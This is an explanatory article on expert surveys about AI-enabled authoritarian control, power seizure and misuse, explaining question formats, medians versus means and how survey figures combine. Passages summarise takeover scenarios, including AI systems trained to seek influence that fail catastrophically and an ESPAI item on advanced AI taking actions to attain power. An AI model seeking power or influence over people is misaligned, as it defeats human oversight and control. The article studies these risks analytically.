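# Expert Surveys on AI-Enabled Authoritarian Control and Seizure of Power

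## What do these surveys ask, and what is needed to read them?

Expert surveys on AI collect the judgments of people who build AI systems, study their risks or forecast their effects. Several include a question about political power, such as whether rulers will use AI to control the people they govern, whether someone will misuse it on a catastrophic scale, or whether power and wealth will become more concentrated. Nobody can estimate these risks from past frequencies because advanced AI has no track record, so the surveys rely on opinion. Organisers have surveyed quite different groups, namely authors of machine-learning papers, AI safety researchers, and mixed panels that include policy specialists and experienced forecasters.

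AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, 73% of the AI researchers who rated the scenario said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These researchers rated their concern and did not give a probability for the scenario, so the figure does not mean that it has a 73% chance of happening. Someone who thinks AI-assisted repression is nearly certain but would do limited harm could choose the same answer as someone who thinks it is unlikely but would be ruinous.

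Other surveys ask for probabilities, but of different events. Before comparing two of these figures, it helps to check what each question described and what kind of answer it allowed.

### Five events that are easy to confuse

AI-enabled population control is the use of AI by rulers already in power to watch, censor, manipulate or repress the people they govern. For example, a government might connect face recognition to the street cameras in its capital, and the police might then detain everyone the software recognises from a protest. The same rulers remain in power, but with a firmer hold on it. The ESPAI question is about this kind of control.

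In an AI-enabled power seizure, a person or small group uses AI to take illegitimate control of one or more states. For example, a general might occupy parliament with autonomous weapons controlled by a staff of twenty, rather than with thousands of soldiers who could refuse the order. Many readers who look up surveys on the subject probably have this kind of event in mind, but none of the main surveys has a separate question about it.

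The scenario closest to this topic is "misuse", from an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, published in 2021. The organisers defined it as the intentional misuse of AI, by one or more actors, that causes an existential catastrophe, and they put wars caused by AI developments in a separate category. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which can include permanent tyranny. The definition would cover a coup that leads to a permanent world dictatorship, but also a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen and kills everyone, which has nothing to do with government. It would not cover a coup in one country whose regime collapses after ten years.

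Power centralization is broader still. The term comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which experts see the panel's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The description given to the experts covers "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups" and the inequality that follows. Suppose three companies own the models on which most hospitals, banks and ministries depend, and keep most of the profit. This would count as power centralization even if elections continued and no government fell. Experts rating this item could therefore have pictured either a case like this or a junta.

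Democratic decline means that a country's elections, courts and press lose their independence until the country no longer counts as a democracy. For example, a governing party might pack the constitutional court, close the two largest opposition newspapers and then win an election that no other party could have won. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about democratic decline in the ninth wave of its survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's account of that wave, measures it by how many of the world's ten largest economies are classified as authoritarian in the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. At the time of the survey there were two, China and Russia. This measure is useful because anyone can check it later, but it doesn't isolate the effects of AI. The count would rise if one of the democracies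 became authoritarian without any use of AI, and it would miss even a large increase in AI surveillance inside China because China is already included.

The last event is permanent lock-in, in which a regime becomes so secure that nothing people can do will end it. For example, a dictatorship might use AI systems for its policing, soldiering and paperwork, so that no mutiny or general strike, nor even the ruler's death, could bring it down. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report that draws on a 2019 expert survey, uses the heading "totalitarianism" for a similar outcome, in which AI helps a bad value system gain absolute control over most or all of humanity.

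The surveys tend to ask about lock-in indirectly. It is one possible form of existential catastrophe, so the 2020 "misuse" scenario includes it. The Delphi study used it as an anchor, an example that shows respondents what a step on a scale means. Saeri and colleagues listed "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic harm, on the same step as more than one million deaths. They concede that the two may not be equivalent and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths.

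These events can happen in sequence, as when a group seizes a state, controls its population with AI, and eventually becomes impossible to remove. If every AI-enabled lock-in involves population control, a consistent respondent cannot rate lock-in as more probable than population control. But a respondent can reasonably be far more worried about lock-in than about ordinary AI-assisted repression, even while considering it less likely.

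### Five ways to answer

The response format of a question matters as much as the event it asks about. Below are rough examples of what a questionnaire on these subjects could ask in each format. Only the last question uses the wording of an actual survey.

- Concern scale: "How much concern does AI-enabled population control deserve over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme?"
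- Unconditional probability: "What is the probability that most people will live under AI-enabled population control by 2040?"
- Conditional probability: "If AI outperforms the best humans by 2030, what is the probability that most people will live under AI-enabled population control by 2040?"
- Choice of top concerns: "Which three of these 24 risks worry you most?"
- Open answer: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

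In a concern item, respondents rate how much worry a scenario deserves by choosing from worded options such as "substantial". The result is normally the share of respondents who chose the higher options. People answer these items quickly and readily, but the answers can't be converted into a percentage chance that the scenario will happen.

An unconditional probability is the chance of an event, from 0% to 100%, without assuming that anything else happens. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on the top level gave a 15% probability of catastrophic harm within five years. Strictly speaking, these probabilities are still conditional, because the experts answered once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they do now ("business as usual") and once assuming that they take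 practical and affordable precautions.

With a conditional probability, everything hangs on what stands after the "if". In the 2020 survey it was the disaster itself. The researchers assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. To get from there to an unconditional figure, a reader has to multiply:

P(misuse catastrophe) = P(misuse, given an AI catastrophe) × P(AI catastrophe)

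Two researchers can give the same answer to the survey question and still disagree by a factor of twenty about how likely a misuse catastrophe is. Suppose both give misuse a 10% probability on the assumption that an AI catastrophe occurs. If one puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 20%, that researcher's unconditional probability of a misuse catastrophe is 2%. If the other puts it at 1%, the result is 0.1%.

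LEAP's forecasts depend on an earlier condition, the speed of AI progress. In one scenario, progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. A forecaster's unconditional probability is the average of their probabilities under each speed, weighted by how likely they think that speed is. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance under rapid progress and 10% otherwise, and who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, should put the event at 14% overall (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). Quoting only the 30% would leave out the scenarios this person considers 80% likely.

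A choice of top concerns shows only which risks experts worry about more than others. In the Delphi study, every expert could pick three of the 24 risks, and an expert who thought all 24 trivial could still have picked three. As a baseline, if every expert chose at random, each risk would appear in about 12.5% of the top threes (3 divided by 24). A risk can also fall in the ranking because experts have become more worried about another one, even if they are no less worried about the first.

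Open-ended questions give respondents no list to choose from. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers the last sample question above, then sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. This format shows which worry comes to mind unprompted, but not what respondents would have named second, because the question asks for only one. The results also depend on how narrow the categories are. O'Donovan and colleagues separated "power concentration" from "inequality" and from complaints about "tech companies", whereas the power centralization item in the Delphi study combines concentrated power with the unfair distribution of benefits.

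Interviews are a less structured kind of survey, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is an interview study about AI systems that take over AI research. Power concentration was among the concerns participants raised most often.

### Median and mean

When respondents give numerical estimates, the method used to combine them into a single number can change the main result. Suppose five people estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, is 16%. If the highest estimate had been 12% instead of 62%, the mean would have fallen to 6% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

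Real answers about AI are often lopsided in this way. In one question from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a writer could accurately quote the lower figure to reassure readers or the higher one to alarm them.

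Neither the median nor the mean is the one correct summary of the answers. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean gives every answer equal weight, including those of a worried minority who may have good reasons, but a few careless answers can shift it.

Medians can also mislead in any survey that asks people to divide 100% among several scenarios. Suppose three people each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10% and a mean of 33.3%, so the medians add up to 30% and the means to 100%. A low median in such a survey may reflect disagreement about which scenario is likely, and doesn't necessarily mean that most respondents dismiss all of them.

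Saeri and colleagues report mean probabilities of catastrophic harm, while *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's forecasts. So the two panels' percentages would not be directly comparable even if they had considered the same event.

### The main surveys

The table lists the surveys in the order they were conducted, using the 2023 round for ESPAI. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

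| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Event asked about | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI risk scenarios | August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | Existential catastrophe through intentional misuse of AI, apart from AI-related war | Conditional probability |
| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI 2023) | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778, of whom 1,345 received the concern items | Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | Concern scale |
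| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260, with 3,718 replies to the open question | None given; "power concentration" is a category made from the replies | Open answer |
| *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | August–September 2025 | Researchers at leading AI companies and universities | 25 | Automation of AI research; power concentration came up as a concern | Interview |
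| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Specialists in AI risk and governance | 272, fewer for each single risk | Power centralization | Probability over five levels of harm; choice of top three concerns |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (LEAP, wave 9) | May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Not stated | Number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | Forecasts with and without a condition |

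The ESPAI concern items have answers from only 1,345 of the survey's 2,778 respondents. To fit more questions into the survey, the organisers sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Because the smaller group was picked at random and did not choose itself, it should hold much the same views as the full group.

In the Delphi study, experts rated probability and severity only for risks they claimed to know about, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. The probability estimate for power centralization therefore comes only from experts who consider themselves knowledgeable about it, while its place among the top concerns is based on a question put to the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

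## How concerned are AI researchers about rulers using AI to control their populations?

The 2023 ESPAI asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, all describing ways AI might do harm over the next thirty years. For the scenario that Time (2024) quoted as "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", 73% (about 980 people) answered "substantial" or "extreme".

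Adding the "substantial" and "extreme" answers together shows how many researchers are seriously concerned, but gives little idea of how concerned they are. Suppose 40% of respondents chose "extreme" and 33% chose "substantial" for one scenario, while 10% chose "extreme" and 63% chose "substantial" for another. Both scenarios would be reported at 73%, even though four times as many people were extremely concerned about the first.

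The question covered a thirty-year period ending in 2053 and didn't specify the technology. In the same survey, AI Impacts combined its respondents' forecasts and found a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Respondents who gave the same answer may therefore have pictured very different systems, from software that helps the police match faces to a state whose censors, informers and riot police are all machines.

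### How the scenario ranks among the eleven

Two scenarios about information worried more respondents than the one about rulers. 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, and 79% about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. Rulers using AI to control their populations concerned 73%, the same share as AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Worsening economic inequality followed at 71%. According to Grace and colleagues, only one other scenario drew that level of concern from more than half of respondents.

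Researchers seem to have distinguished between the scenarios rather than calling every bad-sounding one a substantial concern, since five of the eleven received one of the two high ratings from fewer than half of participants. AI Impacts reports that at least a third of participants gave one of these ratings to each scenario, and also to an "other" option that described no scenario. People who rated "other" presumably had some worry of their own in mind, but the result still suggests that a share of about a third is unremarkable in this survey, and the share for rulers is more than twice that.

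A large majority of the respondents consider concern about rulers using AI to control their populations justified, even though many seem to think that the public worries about AI for bad reasons. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Some of the differences between the shares could be due to chance. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

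margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,345) ≈ 0.024

The 73% has a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 71% to 75%. The 1,345 were drawn at random from the 2,778 researchers who replied, but this margin treats them as a random draw from all the researchers who publish at the six venues. As an estimate of what the 2,778 would have said, the 73% has a smaller margin, about 1.7 points, because the organisers put the question to nearly half of them. Neither margin allows for the possibility that researchers who ignored the invitation think differently.

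The six-point gap between the rulers scenario and the manipulation of public opinion is too large to be due to chance. Even if people's answers to the two items were unrelated, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.2 points. The gap between the rulers scenario and false information is 13 points.

The two-point lead over inequality, which amounts to 27 people, is much less secure. Because the same people rated both scenarios, whether the lead could be due to chance depends on how many were seriously concerned about one but not the other. If 150 respondents were seriously concerned about rulers but not inequality, and 123 about inequality but not rulers, the lead could plausibly be chance. If the numbers were 80 and 53, chance would be a poor explanation. The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 190 people were seriously concerned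 about just one of the two. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can count how many were.

Rounding adds to the doubt, since the reported 73% and 71% could be 72.6% and 71.4%. Rulers, dangerous groups and inequality are best treated as tied for third place.

### Which cases the question covers

The scenario clearly covers a dictator who uses AI to read his citizens' messages and choose whom to arrest. It doesn't cover a general's AI-enabled coup against an elected government or a technology company gaining control of a state.

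The distinction is harder to maintain if the general stays in power, because he is then an authoritarian ruler who might well use AI to control the population. A respondent who most fears an AI-enabled coup could reasonably have chosen "extreme" with the years after the coup in mind, while another could have chosen it expecting no coups, only existing dictatorships that become harder to resist. The 73% counts both, so it may include some concern about AI-enabled power seizure, but the published shares don't show how much.

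It is also unclear whether the scenario covers elected governments. If a democracy used face recognition on every camera in its cities to track journalists, someone who reads "authoritarian" as describing how a government behaves might include this case, while someone who reads it as a type of regime would leave it out. A democracy could also become a dictatorship within thirty years, which would bring it into the scenario on either reading.

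The wording also sets no threshold for scale or success. Respondents could have pictured a ruler using AI to run a clumsy censorship filter in one small country, which is close to ordinary repression with newer equipment, or to end organised opposition across a continent, which is close to permanent lock-in. The published result can't show which of these most respondents had in mind.

According to AI Impacts, the organisers refined the questions they added in 2023 through several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. Grace and colleagues say AI researchers were interviewed too. This kind of testing is good at catching wording that confuses computer scientists, but it is less likely to catch an ambiguity that would bother a political scientist, such as whether a prime minister who ignores the constitutional court counts as authoritarian.

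The respondents' expertise is similarly limited. They are well placed to judge whether a system could search a country's phone calls for signs of dissent, but whether that would keep a ruler in power also depends on the loyalty of his officers, the state of the economy and the courage of his opponents. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops, which seems especially relevant to a question about dictatorship.

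### What the neighbouring scenarios add

Because rulers can control people by manipulating them, researchers may have expressed some of their concern about population control when rating the scenario about manipulating public opinion. That scenario doesn't specify who does the manipulating, which could be a ministry of propaganda, a political party, a foreign state or a company that sells advertising. A researcher who thinks rulers will rely mainly on AI propaganda could have given a high rating to either scenario or both.

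If 79% of respondents were seriously concerned about manipulation and 73% about rulers using AI to control their populations, then between 52% (79 + 73 − 100) and 73% were seriously concerned about both. Adding the two percentages, or treating the two groups as separate, would therefore count more than half of respondents twice.

The 73% for the scenario about dangerous groups isn't a good measure of concern about coups. The scenario looks closer to a seizure of power because the people in it don't yet rule, and its wording could cover a military faction that builds a drone army to storm the capital. But the example AI Impacts gave was engineered viruses, which are poorly suited to governing a country and probably led most respondents to think of terrorism and mass death.

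The scenario about inequality describes AI systems that worsen it "by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals". This is close to power centralization in the Delphi study, but without the concentrated power. For example, AI could make the owners of three companies immensely rich while parliament continues to tax and regulate them as before. Economic inequality would grow with little change in political control, so a respondent could be extremely worried about this outcome without expecting anyone to lose a vote or a right.

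ESPAI also asked about AI systems seeking power themselves. In the 2023 round, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent rated below an even chance, although Grace and colleagues stress that there was no consensus on it. This result has no direct bearing on human power seizures. An AI system that never seeks power for itself could still be very useful to a general who does, perhaps more so because it would have no ambitions that conflict with his.

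### Earlier and later rounds

The questions about concern appear to have been new in 2023. Grace and colleagues mention new questions on "diverse potential risks" and give no earlier figures for the eleven scenarios, though they compare many of their other results with those of 2022, including the answers on extinction and on the priority of safety research.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the survey, from 2016. Its table of answers on AI progress and safety has no item about rulers. The closest question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median answers were 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Researchers who feared AI-assisted dictatorship could only have included it in one of these two categories,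 so the results don't separate that fear from others, such as mass unemployment or war.

As a result, we don't know whether researchers were already this concerned about rulers using AI to control their populations before the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI earlier that year. The 73% could reflect a settled view among researchers or a reaction to these events.

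The one later measurement is the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports how many respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for several scenarios. It gives one combined range for the scenarios about rulers, dangerous groups and inequality.

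| Scenario | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

The share for rulers therefore fell by between one and four points. Portfolio doesn't report how many of the 1,580 researchers rated the scenarios. If all of them did, chance could account for a difference of up to about 3.3 points between the two rounds. If the proportion was the same as in 2023, about 765 people rated them, and chance could account for about 4 points. In either case, chance could explain a fall of one to three points. A fall of four would be harder to attribute to chance, but it would still be small.

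The two rounds support at most the conclusion that concern about rulers stayed at around seven in ten and did not rise noticeably. The shares for false information and manipulation fell along with the share for rulers, but the scenarios don't provide independent evidence of a trend if the same people rated all of them. A group of respondents who happened to be slightly less worried in general would lower every share at once.

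This stability is a little surprising, because other answers became more alarming. Portfolio reports that the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042, and that the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. One possible explanation is that AI-enabled population control doesn't require human-level AI. A researcher who thinks a dictator needs only cameras, phone records and present-day software has no reason to worry more when human-level AI is forecast five years sooner. The expected arrival date also fell within the thirty-year period in both rounds.

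In December 2024, more researchers were seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. According to Portfolio, 46% considered a powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of an AI that causes a catastrophe. Both shares are at least 23 points below the share for rulers, a gap much too wide to be due to chance.

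## How much of the existential risk from AI do safety researchers put down to deliberate human misuse?

In August 2020, the typical AI safety or governance researcher attributed roughly a tenth of the existential risk from AI to deliberate misuse. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios had caused it. The median estimate for misuse was between 10% and 12.5%. The organisers published that range for all five of their named scenarios, without a separate figure for each.

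The probability of AI-enabled power seizure is hard to estimate from these answers, because misuse includes much besides dictatorship and some dictatorships fit better under other options.

Clarke and colleagues sent the survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that study AI safety or governance, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Seventy-five (56%) replied. The respondents already worked on the dangers of AI, so they weren't representative of AI researchers in general.

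### The definition and the options

The organisers used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which can include permanent tyranny as well as extinction. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone would be too narrow a definition, because people who study these risks are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes in which humanity survives.

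A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The instructions listed three ways this could happen: AI could cause the catastrophe directly, AI could contribute to a catastrophe that would not have happened without it, or humanity could survive but use AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved.

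Respondents then considered six options. The organisers chose the first five because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions.

- **Superintelligence:** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The future then contains very little of what people value. The name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book.
- **"What failure looks like", part 2:** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. This option and the next come from a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
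- **"What failure looks like", part 1:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- **War:** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe. The immediate cause is what people deliberately do, such as firing nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse:** One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause the catastrophe, except in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI.
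- **Other scenarios:** Anything else.

The first three involve misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that don't share human goals. Deliberate harm by people using AI falls only under war and misuse, unless a respondent counted another case under "other".

### How far the respondents disagreed

The means for the named scenarios ranged only from 15% to 18%, and their medians were just as close together. "Other" came highest, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. The small differences among the named scenarios probably mean little. For instance, a median of 12.5% could result from an even number of answers in which the middle two were 10% and 15%.

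Although the medians were similar, most respondents did not think the scenarios were about equally likely. Someone who did would have given each of the six options about 17%, but 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, so at least one researcher thought deliberate misuse would be the most likely cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe.

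Clarke and colleagues also found that answers lay an average of 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. They calculated that this distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had been totally polarised, split evenly into six groups that were each certain of a different option. The actual disagreement was therefore between a third and two-thirds of that level.

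The respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. They rated their confidence from 0, meaning they had picked their answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2, even though the organisers had told them not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is itself a low threshold.

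Respondents disagreed partly along professional lines. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog article summarising the longer, unpublished paper on the survey, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Based on the paper's graphs, the article estimates the difference at about 10% versus 15%, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to a median of 10% to 12.5%. A survey with more policy specialists among its 75 respondents might have produced a noticeably higher figure for misuse.

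Sixty-nine percent of respondents also said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year working on AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to think other scenarios are more likely to happen first, without necessarily deciding that the arguments for the superintelligence scenario were wrong.

### Why the medians fall short of 100%

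The medians for the five named scenarios add up to between 50% and 62.5%, or between 70% and 82.5% with the 20% for "other". The medians don't form a single probability distribution, so they needn't add up to 100%, and the remaining 17.5% to 30% doesn't represent a further risk.

For example, the survey's medians for the three misaligned-AI scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when the organisers added up each respondent's answers for the three scenarios, the median total was 50%.

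Adding medians can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about human-caused catastrophes. Martin adds the medians for war, misuse and "other", and concludes that together they account for around 40% of the probability. But if each respondent's answers added up to 100%, a respondent who gave 50% to the misaligned-AI scenarios had 50% left for the other three options. The median share for those three together would then be 50% rather than 40%.

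The means add up to a total closer to 100%, between 100% and 115%. Any excess could be because respondents skipped scenarios they hadn't thought about for long enough, so the means for misuse and war may come from slightly different groups of people.

### Where a permanent dictatorship belongs

None of the six options is only for AI-enabled power seizures. Suppose a general uses autonomous weapons to take over a nuclear-armed state, conquers the rest of the world and founds a permanent regime. One respondent might classify this as misuse, because the general intentionally used AI for a terrible purpose. Another might choose war, because the definition of misuse excludes wars that happened only because of AI.

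If elected governments built a vast surveillance system to stop terrorists and later governments never dismantled it, a respondent might well choose "other", because nobody set out to misuse anything.

Two readers of the survey have classified tyranny differently. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains the misuse option with three examples: terrorists who destroy the world with new weapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Martin treats the misuse option as mainly about destruction. He created a separate totalitarianism category for "other" answers that described a world that was terrible because it was too stable. He had access to everything respondents wrote under "other", so at least some of them seem to have felt that permanent tyranny did not fit any of the five named scenarios.

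The survey results are therefore consistent with a very wide range of estimates for the share of AI catastrophes that would be permanent human tyrannies. For a respondent who put 50% on misaligned AI, that share could be anywhere from almost zero to the entire remaining 50%. A respondent who gave misuse 10% might have been thinking only of viruses and have put all their worry about dictators under "other".

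Since short-lived coups don't count as existential catastrophes, someone could also consistently think that AI-enabled coups are very likely and still give misuse 1%.

### What the totalitarian scenarios looked like

Martin's report is the best available guide to the kinds of tyranny that respondents may have had in mind. It mistakenly dates the survey to 2019. The survey it describes has the same organisers and options as the one by Clarke and colleagues, who collected answers in August 2020.

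The report includes a version of every scenario respondents raised, and others from Martin's wider reading. He doesn't say which of the five totalitarian scenarios came from respondents, so none of them can safely be treated as a survey answer.

Each scenario starts from an imagined world ten to twenty years ahead, in which AI runs much of the economy and mostly does what its operators want. Martin scores each scenario out of 10 for plausibility and for severity, which is the chance that the scenario would amount to an existential catastrophe if it happened. He describes the scores as initial intuitions without rigorous evidence behind them. The last column of the table below shows which survey option seems to fit each scenario best. Martin doesn't match scenarios to survey options himself.

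| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity | Closest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China gains a huge military lead through AI, becomes totalitarian and conquers the world | 2 | 6 | War |
| Silent Strings | A coalition backed by the Chinese Communist Party spreads a totalitarian ideology through AI propaganda and economic dependence | 3 | 5 | Misuse |
| Freedom in Security | Democracies adopt mass surveillance against AI-assisted terrorism and slide into permanent repression | 3 | 4 | Other |
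| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people with no work and no bargaining power under a tiny, wealthy elite | 6 | 4 | Other |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company secretly builds a superintelligent AI that obeys it, and uses it to become the world's government | 3 | 4 | Misuse |

The last scenario is the clearest case of AI-enabled power seizure, since a company takes control of states it had no right to rule. In "2084", China's rulers tighten their control at home and then seize other countries, which are two separate events. "Freedom in Security" begins as AI-enabled population control by governments that came to power legitimately. "Let Them Eat Cake" is closest to power centralization and might never involve a coup or even much repression. Even a survey option called "totalitarianism" would therefore have combined several events that need to be distinguished here.

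Martin thinks most of these scenarios need too many things to go right for the would-be tyrant. In "2084", China would have to be confident of winning a nuclear war, which he thinks would take about a century's lead in military technology. The company in "Authoritarian Pivotal Act" would have to work out how to make a superintelligent AI obey it, keep this secret while recruiting the necessary talent, and then be willing to take over the world. The democracies in "Freedom in Security" could plausibly expand police powers, but courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist a complete slide into tyranny.

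He rates "Let Them Eat Cake" the most plausible because it mostly extends existing trends and assumes a weak political response to mass unemployment. It is less severe than "2084", partly because an elite with no ideology to impose might not bother to repress people who pose no threat to it.

Martin rates totalitarian scenarios as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity, and considers war the biggest threat he examined. The survey doesn't support the same ranking, since its medians for war and misuse are within 2.5 points of each other. These results don't contradict each other, because Martin scored scenarios he had worked out in detail, while the survey respondents divided a probability among broad categories.

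### From a share of catastrophes to a probability

Multiplying the share given to misuse by the probability of any AI catastrophe turns it into an unconditional probability. With 12.5%, the top of the published range, as the share, the results are:

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Probability of a misuse catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6.25% |

Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is. With no time limit, the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next fifty years, the median was 5%. Multiplying the 10% median by the median share of the risk attributed to misuse gives a 1% to 1.25% probability of an existential catastrophe from misuse.

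That figure could easily be off by a large factor for any particular researcher. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 0.1% to 100%. With the same 12.5% share for misuse, the chance of a catastrophe caused by misuse would range from about one in 8,000 to one in eight.

The 10% figure may also be partly due to the format of the question. Respondents chose from a list with fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%. A researcher who had run a similar survey objected that a list like this makes low answers look more normal.

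A subtler difficulty is that the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Suppose three researchers answer as follows:

| Researcher | Probability of an AI catastrophe | Share due to misuse | Probability of a misuse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The first two columns of numbers each have a median of 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. The correct figure is 3%, which is the median of the three researchers' own probabilities of a misuse catastrophe (3%, 1% and 3%).

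Multiplying the medians can also give too high a figure. If A had answered 10% and 2%, B 2% and 10%, and C 50% and 50%, both medians would still be 10%, and their product would be 1%. But multiplying each researcher's own answers would give 0.2%, 0.2% and 25%, with a median of 0.2%.

Multiplying the mean share for a named scenario (15% to 18%) by the mean probability of catastrophe (23%) gives between 3.5% and 4.1%, but this is the true mean only if the two answers are uncorrelated. A researcher who is nearly sure that misaligned AI will destroy humanity gives a high probability of catastrophe and attributes little of it to misuse, while one who thinks misalignment is easy to fix might do the reverse. If this pattern is common among safety researchers, the product of the means is also too high.

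Clarke and colleagues collected both answers from the same people, so they could multiply each person's two answers and report the median product, but their abbreviated published results don't include this calculation. Without it, "around 1%" is a reasonable guess at the median respondent's estimate of the risk from misuse, not a measured result. The probability respondents gave to a seizure of power could be lower, because misuse includes much else, or higher, because they may have counted some seizures under war or "other".

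### Objections to the definition of an AI catastrophe

When the results came out, several readers argued that the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was too broad. One commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gave the example of a nuclear war in 2050, before anyone has built human-level AI. If a well-designed AI could have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently, so the war technically counts as due to AI.

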